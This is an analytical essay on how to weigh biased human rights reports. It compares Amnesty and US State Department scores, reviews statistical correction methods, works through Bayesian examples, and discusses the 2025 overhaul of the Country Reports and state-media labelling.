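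Brazil is their main example. A military regime ruled the country until 1985. According to an official Brazilian commission, most of the state's political killings and "disappearances" took place between 1971 and 1974, few took place after 1979, and none took place after the regime ended. Yet Brazil's PTS score averaged 3 in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and 4 in the 1990s, when it was a democracy. In 1976 Amnesty reported 800 political prisoners, 23 disappearances and systematic torture, and the PTS scored that report a 3. The State Department's chapter covering 1987 got a 4, although the department wrote that Brazil protected political rights.

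By 1987, human rights groups had started to document how Brazilian police often beat and sometimes killed ordinary criminal suspects. Clark and Sikkink think it quite possible that the police had been just as violent under military rule, when few people were recording it. The later reports were better, but a reader who took the scores at face value would conclude that democracy had made Brazilians less safe from their own government.

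Clark and Sikkink also tested whether longer reports get harsher scores. Using data on Latin America, they predicted each Amnesty-based score from the length of the entry, the previous year's score and the State Department's score for the same year. After conversion to the five-point scale, an entry about 700 words longer, a typical amount of variation, scored roughly a fifth of a level worse. The effect was much weaker for State Department chapters, about 0.07 levels for an extra 5,000 words.

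The test has a weakness common to this whole literature. Clark and Sikkink needed to control for the actual amount of abuse, and the best measure available was the other organization's score. If Amnesty wrote more because it had found abuses that the State Department missed, the result would look the same.

Comparing the two organizations can't reveal when a change in the available information has affected both their scores. If new local groups send the same evidence to the embassy and to Amnesty, both scores rise together and the gap doesn't change. The gap can therefore be small and stable even when there is a large error in the trend, a problem that the political scientist Christopher Fariss later addressed with a statistical model. If the evidence reaches only one of the organizations, a gap opens without any political motive.

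The effect can also run in reverse. *Silencing Their Critics*, which combines data from many countries with evidence from Egypt, finds that a few restrictions on local groups lead to more international criticism, because the groups mobilize and find new ways to get information out. But when a government imposes many kinds of restriction, criticism falls, so the most repressive governments may look better than they are.

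### Disagreements without a motive

Amnesty and the State Department focused on different abuses for much of the period. According to Ron and colleagues, Amnesty began reporting on abuses in war only in 1993, and it concentrated on civil and political rights until 2001. This could help explain why the State Department's scores were harsher for Angola and Mozambique, where civil wars killed hundreds of thousands of people. It wouldn't explain the harsher scores for Vietnam, whose long war ended before the period the scores cover.

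Sometimes one of the reports is missing. Amnesty published no annual report covering 2013, and researchers asked the Political Terror Scale project whether they could substitute State Department scores. The project advised against doing so routinely. If Amnesty gives a country a 4 every year and the State Department gives it a 3, the substitution would make the country appear to improve in 2013 and get worse again in 2014, though neither organization had changed its view. Averaging the available scores causes a similar problem, because the 2013 average would include only the State Department's score.

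Coder error may explain some of the one-level gaps, though probably less than half. Coders disagree much less often than the two organizations' scores differ, and they discuss their disagreements before the project publishes a score. Coder error is also a poor explanation for gaps that follow US alliances, unless coders read chapters on allies more generously.

### Evidence that can break the tie

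The timing of a change can show which organization changed its reporting. When US allies joined the UN Security Council, for example, the State Department's reports on them became milder and Amnesty's did not. But this method detects only changes in bias, so Amnesty could have been too harsh on those countries all along.

Documents that governments release later can settle more. In its 1982 chapter on Guatemala, the State Department described "a marked decrease in killings and disappearances" in the cities after General Efraín Ríos Montt took power that year. It attributed killings of civilians in the countryside to both the army and the guerrillas. A confidential CIA cable from February 1982, which Clark and Sikkink quote, reported that army commanders had orders to destroy every town and village that cooperated with the guerrillas. The cable predates Ríos Montt's takeover, so it can't refute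 the claim that conditions improved afterward, but it does show that US officials knew what the army was doing in the countryside.

The victim counts are more damaging to the department's account. A UN-sponsored truth commission concluded in 1999 that the Guatemalan state had committed genocide against the Mayan population, and 1982 was the worst year for killings and disappearances. The State Department's PTS score was 4 every year from 1980 to 1983, while Amnesty's was 5. Here the department was wrong and Amnesty was much closer to the truth.

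Even so, Amnesty's score was 5, the highest level on the scale, for every year from 1977 to 1985, so it didn't change when the genocide began or ended. The Cingranelli-Richards index, which relies mainly on State Department reports, even showed a slight improvement during the genocide. This may be because a government that kills its opponents has fewer political prisoners.

Truth commissions are the best source of death counts because they compile names and dates, but they count only the victims they can identify. Guatemala's commission documented about 30,000 killings and disappearances and estimated that as many as 200,000 people had died. Truth commissions also tend to appear after a country becomes democratic and chooses to examine its past, so readers have nothing comparable for checking a current report on Saudi Arabia.

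Court findings are narrower still. A criminal trial can establish who carried out a particular massacre, but few cases reach trial, especially where the government controls the judges. An acquittal may mean only that witnesses were afraid to testify. Asylum rulings are a poor check on the Country Reports because courts often rely on those reports.

Datasets of individual events drawn from news reports can partly repeat the two sources they are meant to judge. Ramos, Ron and Thoms (2007), in *Shaping the Northern Media's Human Rights Coverage, 1986–2000*, found that *The Economist* and *Newsweek* covered a country's abuses more when Amnesty paid it more attention. Ron and colleagues had already found, in monthly data, that press coverage and Amnesty's press releases influenced each other. US newspapers were also open to government pressure in the 1980s.

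Most of this evidence is better at proving abuse than at disproving it. A cable or a mass grave can show that the State Department missed a massacre, but almost no document could show that a country's police tortured no one. So even if the department understated abuse as often as Amnesty overstated it, later evidence would expose more of the department's errors. Population surveys are an exception because they count both victims and non-victims. The Liberian survey could therefore correct an exaggerated figure, but few countries have similar surveys on torture.

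### What can be concluded without the truth

Even without knowing the true level of abuse, a reader can tell that the State Department was milder than Amnesty about Saudi Arabia and that US political interests changed what the department wrote. When documents, named victims and testimony agree about an event, a reader can also accept that it happened without deciding which organization is more reliable in general.

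The size of a reporter's error is harder to establish. Guatemala's scores differed by only one level during a genocide, while a one-level gap elsewhere might come from how the reports were coded. The department's failure in Guatemala makes it more plausible that it was also too mild about other US partners, but doesn't show by how much, or that Amnesty was right about them.

Long-run trends are also doubtful, even when both organizations report the same one, because an information effect can push both scores in the same direction. Comparing two countries in the same year, using the same organization's reports, avoids the problem of changing standards, but it still fails if the organization has better access to one country or a political interest in it.

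The truth doesn't necessarily lie between the two reports. It would if the State Department were always too mild and Amnesty always too harsh, but we can't establish either from the scores. In Guatemala, averaging the scores of 4 and 5 would have moved a reader away from the better account.

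## How have researchers combined sources they know to be biased?

A researcher who needs one score for each country and year has to decide how to handle two conflicting reports, even without knowing which is right. Human rights researchers have kept the scores separate, averaged them, used one source's score in place of the other's, subtracted an estimate of the bias, and estimated how informative each source is. Each method has weaknesses, and someone weighing two reports by hand could easily make the same mistakes.

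### Keeping the scores apart, and averaging them

The Political Terror Scale project lets users choose between its separate scores. A researcher can run an analysis once with PTS-S and once with PTS-A. If the result holds both times, it doesn't depend on which organization was right, although both could still share an error. If the results conflict, the separate scores don't help the researcher choose between them, nor would they help an asylum judge or a language model that needs one answer.

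Averaging gives a single answer, and the Political Terror Scale project used to include an average score for each year in its main data file. The project later called averaging "likely problematic" and admitted that it had answered earlier questions about it with "a fair amount of hand-waving."

Averaging works well against random error. If the two organizations' random errors are equally large and unrelated, the error in the average is typically about 29% smaller than in either score alone. The bias in the average, however, is just the average of the two biases:

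bias of the average = (State Department bias + Amnesty bias) / 2

Averaging two organizations' scores gives an unbiased result only if their biases are equal and opposite, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they are. An average also hides disagreement. A country gets a 3 whether both organizations score it 3 or one scores it 2 and the other 4, though a reader should be much less sure of the result in the second case.

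### Letting Amnesty overrule the State Department

The Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) dataset scores torture, extrajudicial killing, disappearance and political imprisonment separately, each from 0 (frequent abuse) to 2 (none). CIRI's coders start with the State Department's chapter on a country and check it against Amnesty's annual report. If the two lead to different scores, they use Amnesty's, to remove the department's favoritism toward allies. Fariss (2014) also notes this rule in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*.

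CIRI can use Amnesty's reports to correct the State Department's account only for countries that Amnesty has covered. For the rest, CIRI uses the State Department's account uncorrected. Amnesty skips more rich countries than poor ones, so a researcher who used CIRI to test whether wealth improves human rights could mistake a difference between sources for an effect of wealth.

CIRI's method also assumes that Amnesty is right whenever it disagrees with the State Department, which is hard to establish for a country like Israel, where both organizations might be biased. The method can discard useful evidence too. If the State Department reported frequent torture by a close ally and Amnesty reported only occasional torture, CIRI's coders would record Amnesty's milder finding, even though the department had a strong incentive not to report frequent torture.

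CIRI's overall index has a separate problem, because it adds up the four scores. Wood and Gibney (2010), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*, object that a country without one type of abuse can't get the worst total, however bad the other types are. Both work on the PTS, a rival to CIRI, but the objection is sound. Adding up the scores may also help explain why Guatemala's index improved during the genocide.

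### Predicting the bias and subtracting it

Political scientists have also tried to correct the State Department's scores directly. They use the country-years that have both scores to estimate how the gap between PTS-S and PTS-A varies with alliances, trade and other measures of a country's value to Washington. They then use those measures to predict the department's bias for each country and subtract it. Suppose they found that a certain kind of ally typically got scores 0.4 levels too mild. An ally of that kind with a PTS-S of 3 would get a corrected score of 3.4.

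Unlike CIRI's, this method can correct scores for countries that Amnesty doesn't cover, because the second stage needs only the country's characteristics. The researchers also recommend dropping all data from before 1980, when the department covered fewer countries. They reanalyzed an earlier study of international conflict and repression to show that such corrections can affect a study's conclusions.

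One might object that trade with the United States could improve a government's conduct as well as its chapter in the State Department report. The researchers reply that a real improvement would leave the gap between the State Department and Amnesty scores unchanged. This reply works if Amnesty's own bias is unrelated to factors such as trade. But if Amnesty is too severe on prominent US partners, the method will wrongly adjust State Department scores that were already accurate.

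The correction also depends on the kind of country, not on what the department wrote that year, so a frank chapter on an ally gets the same adjustment as an evasive one. If an embassy reported widespread killing by a friendly army, the formula would make the score even harsher, although that chapter probably needed no correction. If the researcher then rounds the results to whole levels, the correction in the example disappears because the 3.4 becomes a 3 again.

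### Estimating how informative each source is

A latent variable model treats a government's real conduct as an unobserved quantity that influences several imperfect measures. It estimates both the conduct and the quality of each measure from how the measures vary together, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a trusted source in advance. Fariss used 13 measures covering 1949 to 2010. Eight came from human rights reports, including PTS-S, PTS-A and CIRI's four scores. The other five recorded whether events such as genocide, mass killing or political executions occurred.

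The basic equation gives the probability that a measure falls into a particular category:

P(y_itj = k) = F(α_jk − β_j θ_it) − F(α_j,k−1 − β_j θ_it)

Here y_itj is the score that measure j gives country i in year t, and k is one of its possible values. θ_it is the country's real, unobserved respect for physical integrity, with higher numbers meaning better conduct. PTS scores must be reversed to fit this form because 5 is the worst level. F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number into a probability. The α terms are cut points, which determine how good a government's conduct must be to reach the next category. β_j is the measure's weight, or how sharply it separates good conduct from bad.

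An invented example shows the effect of the weight, β. A measure labels governments "abusive" or "not abusive," with a cut point of 0. One government is bad (θ = −1) and another is better (θ = 1). If β is 1, the bad government is labeled "abusive" with probability 0.73 and the better one with probability 0.27, so the label is 2.7 times as likely for the bad government. If β is 3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the label is about 20 times as likely for the bad government. These likelihood ratios measure how strongly a report should change a reader's mind.

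The model estimates every θ, α and β together. It assumes that a country's conduct this year is probably close to last year's, and it gives a range of uncertainty around each estimate. If Amnesty published nothing on a country, the estimate is less certain, but the country stays in the data.

The weights measure agreement with the other measures, not accuracy. If most of the measures shared a bias, an accurate one would look uninformative. The model also assumes that the measures are related only through the government's real conduct. But PTS-S, a separate torture scale and CIRI's four scores all use State Department chapters. If the department left torture out of a chapter, several supposedly separate measures could improve at once. Some of the event data also draw on Amnesty or State Department reports as secondary sources. Fariss reran the model without assuming that measures for the same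 country and year were independent and got the same general pattern over time.

### Stricter reports and the dispute over the trend

Fariss mainly wanted to correct for the information effect that Clark and Sikkink had described, and for stricter definitions of abuse. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment could count as torture in future. The torture section in the State Department's chapter on Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. CIRI coded torture there as frequent in both years, but the same code may have represented different amounts of torture.

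To allow for this, Fariss let the cut points for measures drawn from the reports change from year to year, so that α_jk became α_tjk. In the invented example with a weight of 1, raising the cut point from 0 to 1 increases the better government's chance of being labeled "abusive" from 27% to 50%, with no change in its conduct. Fariss kept the cut points for the event data fixed, reasoning that their compilers revise old entries as evidence emerges, whereas nobody revises an old Country Report. He also reasoned that mass killings are easier to identify than torture.

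Average conduct hardly changed over the decades in the model with fixed standards, but improved from a low point in the 1970s when the standards were allowed to change. The second model also fit the data better, by about 1,300 points on a statistic that penalizes complexity, where a difference of 10 counts as substantial. Fariss's *Supplementary Appendix* reports that the standards behind CIRI's torture score and PTS-S changed most.

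The choice of model can reverse a finding. When the model held standards fixed, countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture seemed to treat people worse than similar countries that hadn't, but when it let standards change, they seemed to treat people somewhat better. Neither result establishes that the treaty caused the difference.

Two other findings support the idea that the reports changed. In *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, Park, Greene and Colaresi used software to extract the categories of rights discussed in the reports, and found evidence that more information had changed how monitors judge governments. In 2016, PTS coders rescored about 200 State Department chapters covering 2005, with the dates removed. More than two-thirds got the same score as in 2006, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So the coders hadn't become noticeably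 stricter, at least over that decade.

The improving trend is more doubtful. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) replaced every measure of lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and Fariss' model still produced the same improving trend. Their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* reports similar trends from several ways of generating the random numbers, and from the five mass-killing measures alone. When Cingranelli and Filippov relaxed the model's assumptions so that every measure could have a similar effect, they found no improvement.

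Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that the critics had confused the way academics code reports with the way monitors produce them. Fariss also denied giving mass killings extra weight. The estimated weights are nearly the same whether the model assumes fixed or changing standards, and the two versions differ only in how they treat the cut points.

That reply is right about the weights but doesn't remove the problem. If the cut points for the reports can move every year, the model can treat a worldwide change in the reports as a change in standards. The long-run trend then has to come mostly from measures with fixed cut points, as the random numbers showed, and those measures mostly record mass killing. Fariss says in the appendix that comparisons over time would be impossible if every measure's cut points could move.

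Torture and imprisonment may not have declined along with mass killing. Wood and Gibney point out that the Soviet Union's PTS scores were only 2 or 3 in the early 1980s, because earlier mass violence and constant surveillance had made open violence less necessary. A government can stop killing on a large scale because its opponents are already too frightened to act. The case that reporting standards have become stricter is therefore stronger than the case that governments now behave better.

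Fariss' model has a more basic limitation in handling political bias. Its cut points change by year but not by country, so it assumes the State Department applies the same standard to Israel and Nicaragua in any given year. A researcher could add separate cut points for US allies, but would then need a measure that applies one standard to allies and rivals to distinguish lenient reporting from good behavior.

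### Why a biased adviser can be worth hearing

The methods described so far are mostly meant to remove bias, whereas research on political advice examines what a decision maker can learn from an adviser whose bias is known. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational person would use imperfect advice. He found that, under certain reasonable conditions, the person should selectively seek out biased sources, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value beyond informing the decision.

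Another invented example shows how this can happen. A leader is 80% confident that a plan is good and will drop it only if confidence falls below 50%. A neutral adviser warns against 75% of bad plans and 25% of good ones. After a warning from this adviser, the leader's confidence falls to 57%, so the plan goes ahead. A second adviser is biased toward plans of this kind and misses more of the bad ones, warning against only 40% of them, but warns against just 2% of the good ones. After a warning from the biased adviser, the leader's confidence falls to 17% and the leader drops the plan, so only this adviser's warning can change the decision.

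In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and examined three historical decisions. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't. Lawyers use similar reasoning about statements against interest, which are more believable because the speaker had a reason not to make them.

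A single passage in a State Department chapter can contain statements for and against the department's interest. In its chapter on Colombia covering 2002, the department attributed only "a small percentage" of the country's abuses to state security forces, but also wrote that some of their members "collaborated with paramilitary groups that committed serious abuses." Colombia was a US partner, so the department had a reason to play down the army's role. The admission about collaboration therefore deserves more weight than the reassuring percentage.

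This reasoning requires knowing the speaker's interests. A department might criticize a friendly government to put pressure on it, or include a few mild criticisms to make the rest of a chapter look balanced. Such statements would only appear to be against the department's interest.

Advisers may also change what they say depending on who else is consulted. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do better to stop consulting the aligned one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias keeps growing, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. A second source can therefore affect how honest the first one is, as well as add information. For example, embassy officers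 know that Amnesty may publish on the same country, and this may affect what they report.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule puts these ideas into numbers. It combines a reader's prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing a report, with how likely the report would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a government is committing severe abuse. If the government is a US ally, the department that writes the official report will report severe abuse with probability 0.50 when it is occurring and 0.05 when it isn't. For a rival, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30. The department therefore misses more of the severe abuse by allies and falsely accuses rivals more often.

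When the report on an ally says "severe," the reader's new belief is:

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 = 0.81

The top line is the probability that the abuse is real and the report says so. The bottom line adds the probability of a false accusation. The same calculation gives the other results:

| Official report (invented numbers) | Probability if abuse is severe | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
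|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, "severe" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Rival, "severe" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Ally, "not severe" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Rival, "not severe" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A ratio above 1 raises the reader's belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio near 1 barely changes it. For the ally, a report of "severe" abuse is strong evidence and a report of "not severe" is weak evidence. For the rival, "not severe" is the stronger evidence, because the department would probably have reported severe abuse if it had existed.

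Suppose an NGO investigates the ally independently and says "severe," which it does with probability 0.90 when the abuse is real and 0.20 when it isn't. The likelihood ratio of that finding is 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. To update on the finding, we multiply this ratio by the odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. After the official "not severe," the odds are 0.15 to 0.665, or about 0.23. Multiplying by 4.5 gives about 1.0, which is a probability of 0.50.

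If the country were a rival, the same two reports would bring the reader's estimate to only 0.22, because an official report that clears a rival deserves more weight than one that clears an ally. Averaging would treat the two cases alike, and so would CIRI's method, which would record "severe" for both.

In the example, a State Department accusation against an ally is stronger evidence than the NGO's accusation (a ratio of 10 compared with 4.5), but a State Department accusation against a rival is weaker (a ratio of 3). A single trust rating for the State Department could not reproduce these results, because the right weight depends on which country the report covers and whether the finding is favorable or unfavorable.

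The invented numbers are hard to replace with real ones. The 0.81 depends heavily on the assumption that the department falsely accuses allies only 5% of the time. If the true rate were 15%, the reader's belief would be 0.59. Estimating the true rate would require a set of allies known not to have committed severe abuse, and evidence that clears a government is scarce. The department also tends to soften its descriptions of abuse by allies, so a realistic calculation would need a probability for each level of severity. These probabilities would need updating whenever the department changed how it wrote the reports.

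### When one report copies another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each report adds new evidence. Suppose a second NGO with the same record as the first also says "severe" about the ally. If it did its own investigation, its report also has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the reader's belief from 0.50 to 0.82.

If the second NGO simply repeated the first one's finding, it would have said "severe" whether or not the abuse was real. The second report's likelihood ratio, given the first, is therefore 1, and belief should stay at 0.50. A reader who multiplied by 4.5 again would count one investigation twice and become far too confident.

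Most real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. If the second NGO copies the first 60% of the time and otherwise investigates for itself, the probability that it repeats the accusation is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96 when the abuse is real and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68 when it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.4, and the reader's belief rises to 0.59.

This matters for human rights reports because, as Fariss notes, both Amnesty and the State Department rely on other NGOs. The dependence is visible when the department cites Amnesty, as it did in its chapter on Yemen, but harder to see when an embassy officer and an Amnesty researcher have interviewed the same local lawyer and neither names the source.

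A repeated claim can still be useful evidence if the organization repeating it was selective. Suppose the State Department reads NGO accusations against an ally and repeats half of the true ones but only a tenth of the false ones (again, invented numbers). Its repetition of an accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 5, even though it did no original investigation, because it checked the claim and had a political reason to leave it out. If the accusations were against a rival, the department might repeat nearly all of them, true or false, and the repetition would add almost no evidence.

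Reports that rely on the same sources can also miss the same abuses. If a government shuts down the local groups that give information to both Amnesty and the embassy, both may report less abuse the next year. A reader who treated the two milder reports as independent would count the loss of the same witnesses twice as evidence that conditions had improved.

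## Does a source's bias stay the same over time?

Every method of correcting for a source's bias relies on the source's past reports, so applying the correction to a new report assumes that the source still writes the way it used to. The State Department's reporting shifted after about 1990, when its average scores caught up with Amnesty's. It shifted again, much more abruptly, in the edition covering 2024, which the department released in August 2025.

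US immigration courts have to decide whether to keep trusting the State Department's human rights reports. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, has generally found the reports "reliable," including in rulings from 1997 and 2007. Asylum lawyers can now use the National Immigration Project's *Comparison Charts of 2023 and 2024 Department of State Human Rights Reports* (2026) to compare the last two editions in a court filing and argue that the new one doesn't deserve the same trust.

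### What the department told its staff to cut

In early 2025, NPR obtained a memo to the State Department employees who were editing the reports. According to NPR's story on the release, the editors had to cut roughly two-thirds of the content, including whole categories of abuse not "explicitly required by statute." For each type of violation that remained, they were to keep one "illustrative incident," however widespread the abuse was. They also had to flag the chapters on 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, for review by a political appointee, Samuel Samson.

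The editors deleted thousands of violations from drafts that embassy officers had prepared in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. When GAO audited the chapters covering 1989, it found the opposite in some cases. Embassies had excused friendly governments, and reviewers in Washington had removed the excuses. So knowing where bias entered the reports in one period may not help a reader find it in another.

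By NPR's measure, the published chapters were about one-third as long as the previous year's. They omitted topics including elections, discrimination, government corruption, and freedom of assembly and association. The department had covered several of these topics since at least the edition covering 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration’s Foreign Policy* (2026).

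The limit of one incident could distort PTS scores more than the missing topics do. The PTS never counted unfair elections or corruption, but its coders have to judge how common torture and killing are. If a chapter describes one case of torture without a word such as "widespread," the coder can't tell whether it was an isolated crime or a national practice. Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage from Changes to the US State Department’s Human Rights* warns that authoritarian governments could exploit the same ambiguity by claiming that the few cited violations are rare.

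A report can also keep a section while weakening its content. Congress requires the department to cover transnational repression, so that section remained. But Freedom House found that some chapters filled it with unrelated information and others left out notable incidents, such as physical attacks on Nicaraguan and Venezuelan exiles in Costa Rica and Chile.

### The case for shorter reports

The State Department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and accessible, follow the law more closely, and align them with the administration's executive orders. Some members of Congress praised the new edition's readability, according to the Congressional Research Service.

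The legal argument has some merit. Congress requires a "full and complete report" on internationally recognized human rights, but the law names only some topics, such as press freedom. Earlier administrations also added and removed topics that the law doesn't name. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2025) harshly attacks the new edition but concedes that the edition may meet the minimum legal requirements. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, doubts even that, because he thinks a "full and complete" account can't leave out major categories of rights.

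Complaints about the older reports also came from people who wanted the United States to promote human rights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, a former assistant secretary of state for human rights calls the new edition "a creditable effort" and says the reports had grown immensely long and "unbalanced." The article also criticizes the administration for its lack of interest in human rights policy. Its author held the post from 1982 to 1985, when the department was badly understating the killings in Guatemala, so the shorter reports of that time are not an obvious model of balance.

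The more serious charge is that the department treated governments differently according to their relations with the administration. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. State Department's Human Rights Report Puts Politics Above Human Rights* (2025) alleges that even the remaining sections had "arbitrary omissions" that depended on the country.

### The same countries, one year apart

Jessica Zhu, a law student, and Beth Van Schaack, a former US ambassador for global criminal justice, tested this charge for Opinio Juris. With ChatGPT's help, they compared the chapters covering 2024 with earlier ones on the same countries. These are some of the differences they found:

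| Country | Chapter covering 2023 | Chapter covering 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Torture, arbitrary detention, deaths in custody, overcrowded prisons | "No credible reports of significant human rights abuses"; gang violence at "a historic low" |
| Hungary | Human rights situation "deteriorated" | No credible reports of significant abuses; government "took credible steps" to punish abusers |
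| Israel | 103 pages, with evidence from several Israeli human rights groups | Nine pages, with two sentences on violence against detainees |
| South Africa | Discussion of minorities and other groups included victims of xenophobic violence and Black South Africans | The same discussion concerned only white Afrikaners; human rights situation "significantly worsened" |
| France | Effects of state secularism on all religious groups, particularly Muslims and Jews | Antisemitism only |

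A shorter format could account for much of the missing detail, but it doesn't explain why the department went from criticizing Hungary to clearing it, or why it said conditions in South Africa had become much worse. Trump was an ally of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and had accused South Africa of "white genocide."

In its Hungary chapter covering 2023, the department cited a survey in which 49% of respondents held moderately or strongly antisemitic views. In the chapter covering 2024, it left out the survey and wrote that Orbán had made fighting antisemitism "a top priority." A change in topics can't explain this omission, because antisemitism was one of the few subjects that the department still covered explicitly.

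In the chapter on Israel covering 2024, the department didn't mention civilian casualties in Gaza, although the United Nations had reported more than 45,000 deaths there by mid-December. The department did accuse Hamas and Hezbollah of violating the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch adds that the department disregarded mass forced displacement and the use of starvation as a weapon of war.

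The chapter on El Salvador is also internally inconsistent. Below the summary line about no credible reports, the department cites reports of extrajudicial executions, enforced disappearances and mistreatment by police. It also gives the police force's count of complaints against its officers, including 23 of sexual abuse by mid-August. If a search program returned only the summary to a language model, the model would miss the contrary evidence later in the chapter.

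These comparisons are limited because Zhu and Van Schaack chose chapters that illustrated their argument, and Van Schaack served in the administration that produced the earlier edition. Nobody seems to have repeated the statistical tests of the Cold War reports on all the new chapters. Length alone is also a poor measure of favoritism. The chapters on El Salvador and Moldova both shrank by more than 75%, but these critics don't name Moldova among the friendly governments. Some cuts helped US rivals. The department left out violations of free assembly in China, and Human Rights Watch says it failed to acknowledge how widely Russia imprisons people for political reasons.

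Human rights groups and officials who served under Biden have made the charge of favoritism, but the conservative Washington Examiner also describes milder treatment of El Salvador, Hungary and Qatar in *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling*.

The edition covering 2023 wasn't a neutral baseline either. Zhu and Van Schaack acknowledge that its chapter on Israel also lacked a full account of Israeli violations in Gaza, and Amnesty had accused the Biden administration of double standards over its security partners. Comparing the two editions can show how the department's account changed, but not how accurate either edition was.

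### When the department criticizes its allies

In most chapters covering 2024, the department wrote little about free speech, but its chapter on the United Kingdom documented speech restrictions at length. The department also reported that conditions in Germany had worsened, citing limits on expression, and criticized Brazilian courts for disproportionate action against online speech. American officials believe that European speech restrictions target right-wing politicians, according to Global News' *U.S. human rights reports criticize NATO allies, minimize some abuses*.

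In 2025, the administration had its own reasons to criticize Britain, so the department's criticism was no longer more believable just because Britain is an ally. Vice President JD Vance had publicly objected to British speech restrictions. The department also described Britain's enforcement of media laws as "two-tier," which, as The Spokesman-Review noted, echoed right-wing leaders such as Nigel Farage, a Trump ally. A reader who relied on Cold War evidence that the department usually protects allies could mistake this for a statement against interest and give it too much weight, though the criticism may still be accurate.

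Statistical corrections would fail here too. A formula based on past alliances would adjust the chapter on Britain as if it were too mild, and Fariss' model could allow for a new standard in 2024 only if that standard applied to every country.

Some of the new findings run against the administration's interests. The department reported that conditions in Haiti had become significantly worse while the administration was ending the temporary protection that kept many Haitians from being deported. That finding deserves more weight than the reassuring summary on El Salvador, whose government was accepting deportees from the United States. The department's finding that conditions had also worsened in Venezuela is harder to weigh, because it made deportations harder to defend but suited the administration's hostility to the Venezuelan government.

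### The reports covering 2025

By law, the reports covering 2025 were due on February 25, 2026. The department still hadn't released them on July 2, according to the Congressional Research Service.

When the previous edition came out, the department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, predicted that the next would have a clearer "framework of what matters to the Trump administration." In November 2025 the department reportedly told embassies to cover diversity programs, the prevalence of abortion, gender-transition surgery among children, and mass migration. The law doesn't require coverage of any of these topics, so the instructions weaken the argument that the department shortened the previous edition to follow the statute more closely.

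The department could also change what counts as an abuse. Zhu and Van Schaack say it will treat diversity programs, public funding for abortion and hate speech laws as human rights violations. A country that has had the same hate speech law for 20 years could therefore appear to have committed new violations.

Hungary may be a useful test. Orbán's party lost power in the April 2026 election, after the Trump administration had urged Hungarians to support it. A chapter on 2025 would cover a year when Orbán still governed, but the department would release it after his defeat. If the tone became harsher without new evidence about that year, the likely reason would be that the department had less to gain from protecting him. The new instructions on topics and sources would still make the comparison imperfect.

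### When a news agency changes category

The same problem arises when researchers give each news outlet a permanent label. The State Media Monitor database sorts state and public media into seven levels of government control, based on their funding, ownership, governance and editorial independence. According to its *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), the agency, which runs Voice of America, was in an independent category from 2022 to 2024 but has been state-controlled since 2025.

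The 2025 decision followed an executive order to shrink the agency, the appointment of politically aligned leaders, funding freezes, and mass administrative leave for journalists. These events changed who controlled the agency, but they weren't evidence that its articles had become less accurate. Evidence about content came later, when NPR reported in January 2026 that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticize Trump. In March, four of the broadcaster's journalists sued, alleging that management had suppressed coverage. The government has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit.

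A description of training data can change depending on which year's source labels are used. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large collections of web text used to train language models and found 15.7 million English pages from US state and public media. When they applied the 2025 labels to pages from every year since 2013, 58.3% of the US pages counted as state-controlled. With the 2024 labels, all of the same pages would have counted as independent.

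The 2025 label is probably a poor description of most of those pages. Voice of America broadcast in 49 languages before March 2025, but in only eight, not including English, in October 2026. The collection also ends in mid-2025, so most of its English articles from the broadcaster must predate the takeover.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to use historical labels in later work. Their worldwide finding depends less on which year's labels they use. The controlled share of state media pages in English rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 with the 2025 labels, and from 33% to 82% with the 2022 labels. Out-of-date labels may therefore distort a worldwide trend only slightly but still produce the wrong result for one country.

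A label can also cover too many outlets. Li and colleagues listed Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia under the agency's state-controlled label. In its October 2026 profile, State Media Monitor limited that label to the agency's federal broadcasters. It said these two networks, separate nonprofits that the agency funds, need individual assessments.

### What a missing section means

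After the department changed its format, the absence of a subject from a chapter became much weaker evidence. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 0.60 probability that a country's prisons are abusive. In the old format, the department reports prison abuse in 95% of countries where it occurs and, wrongly, in 20% of countries where it doesn't. After the department drops its section on prisons, these figures fall to 10% and 2%.

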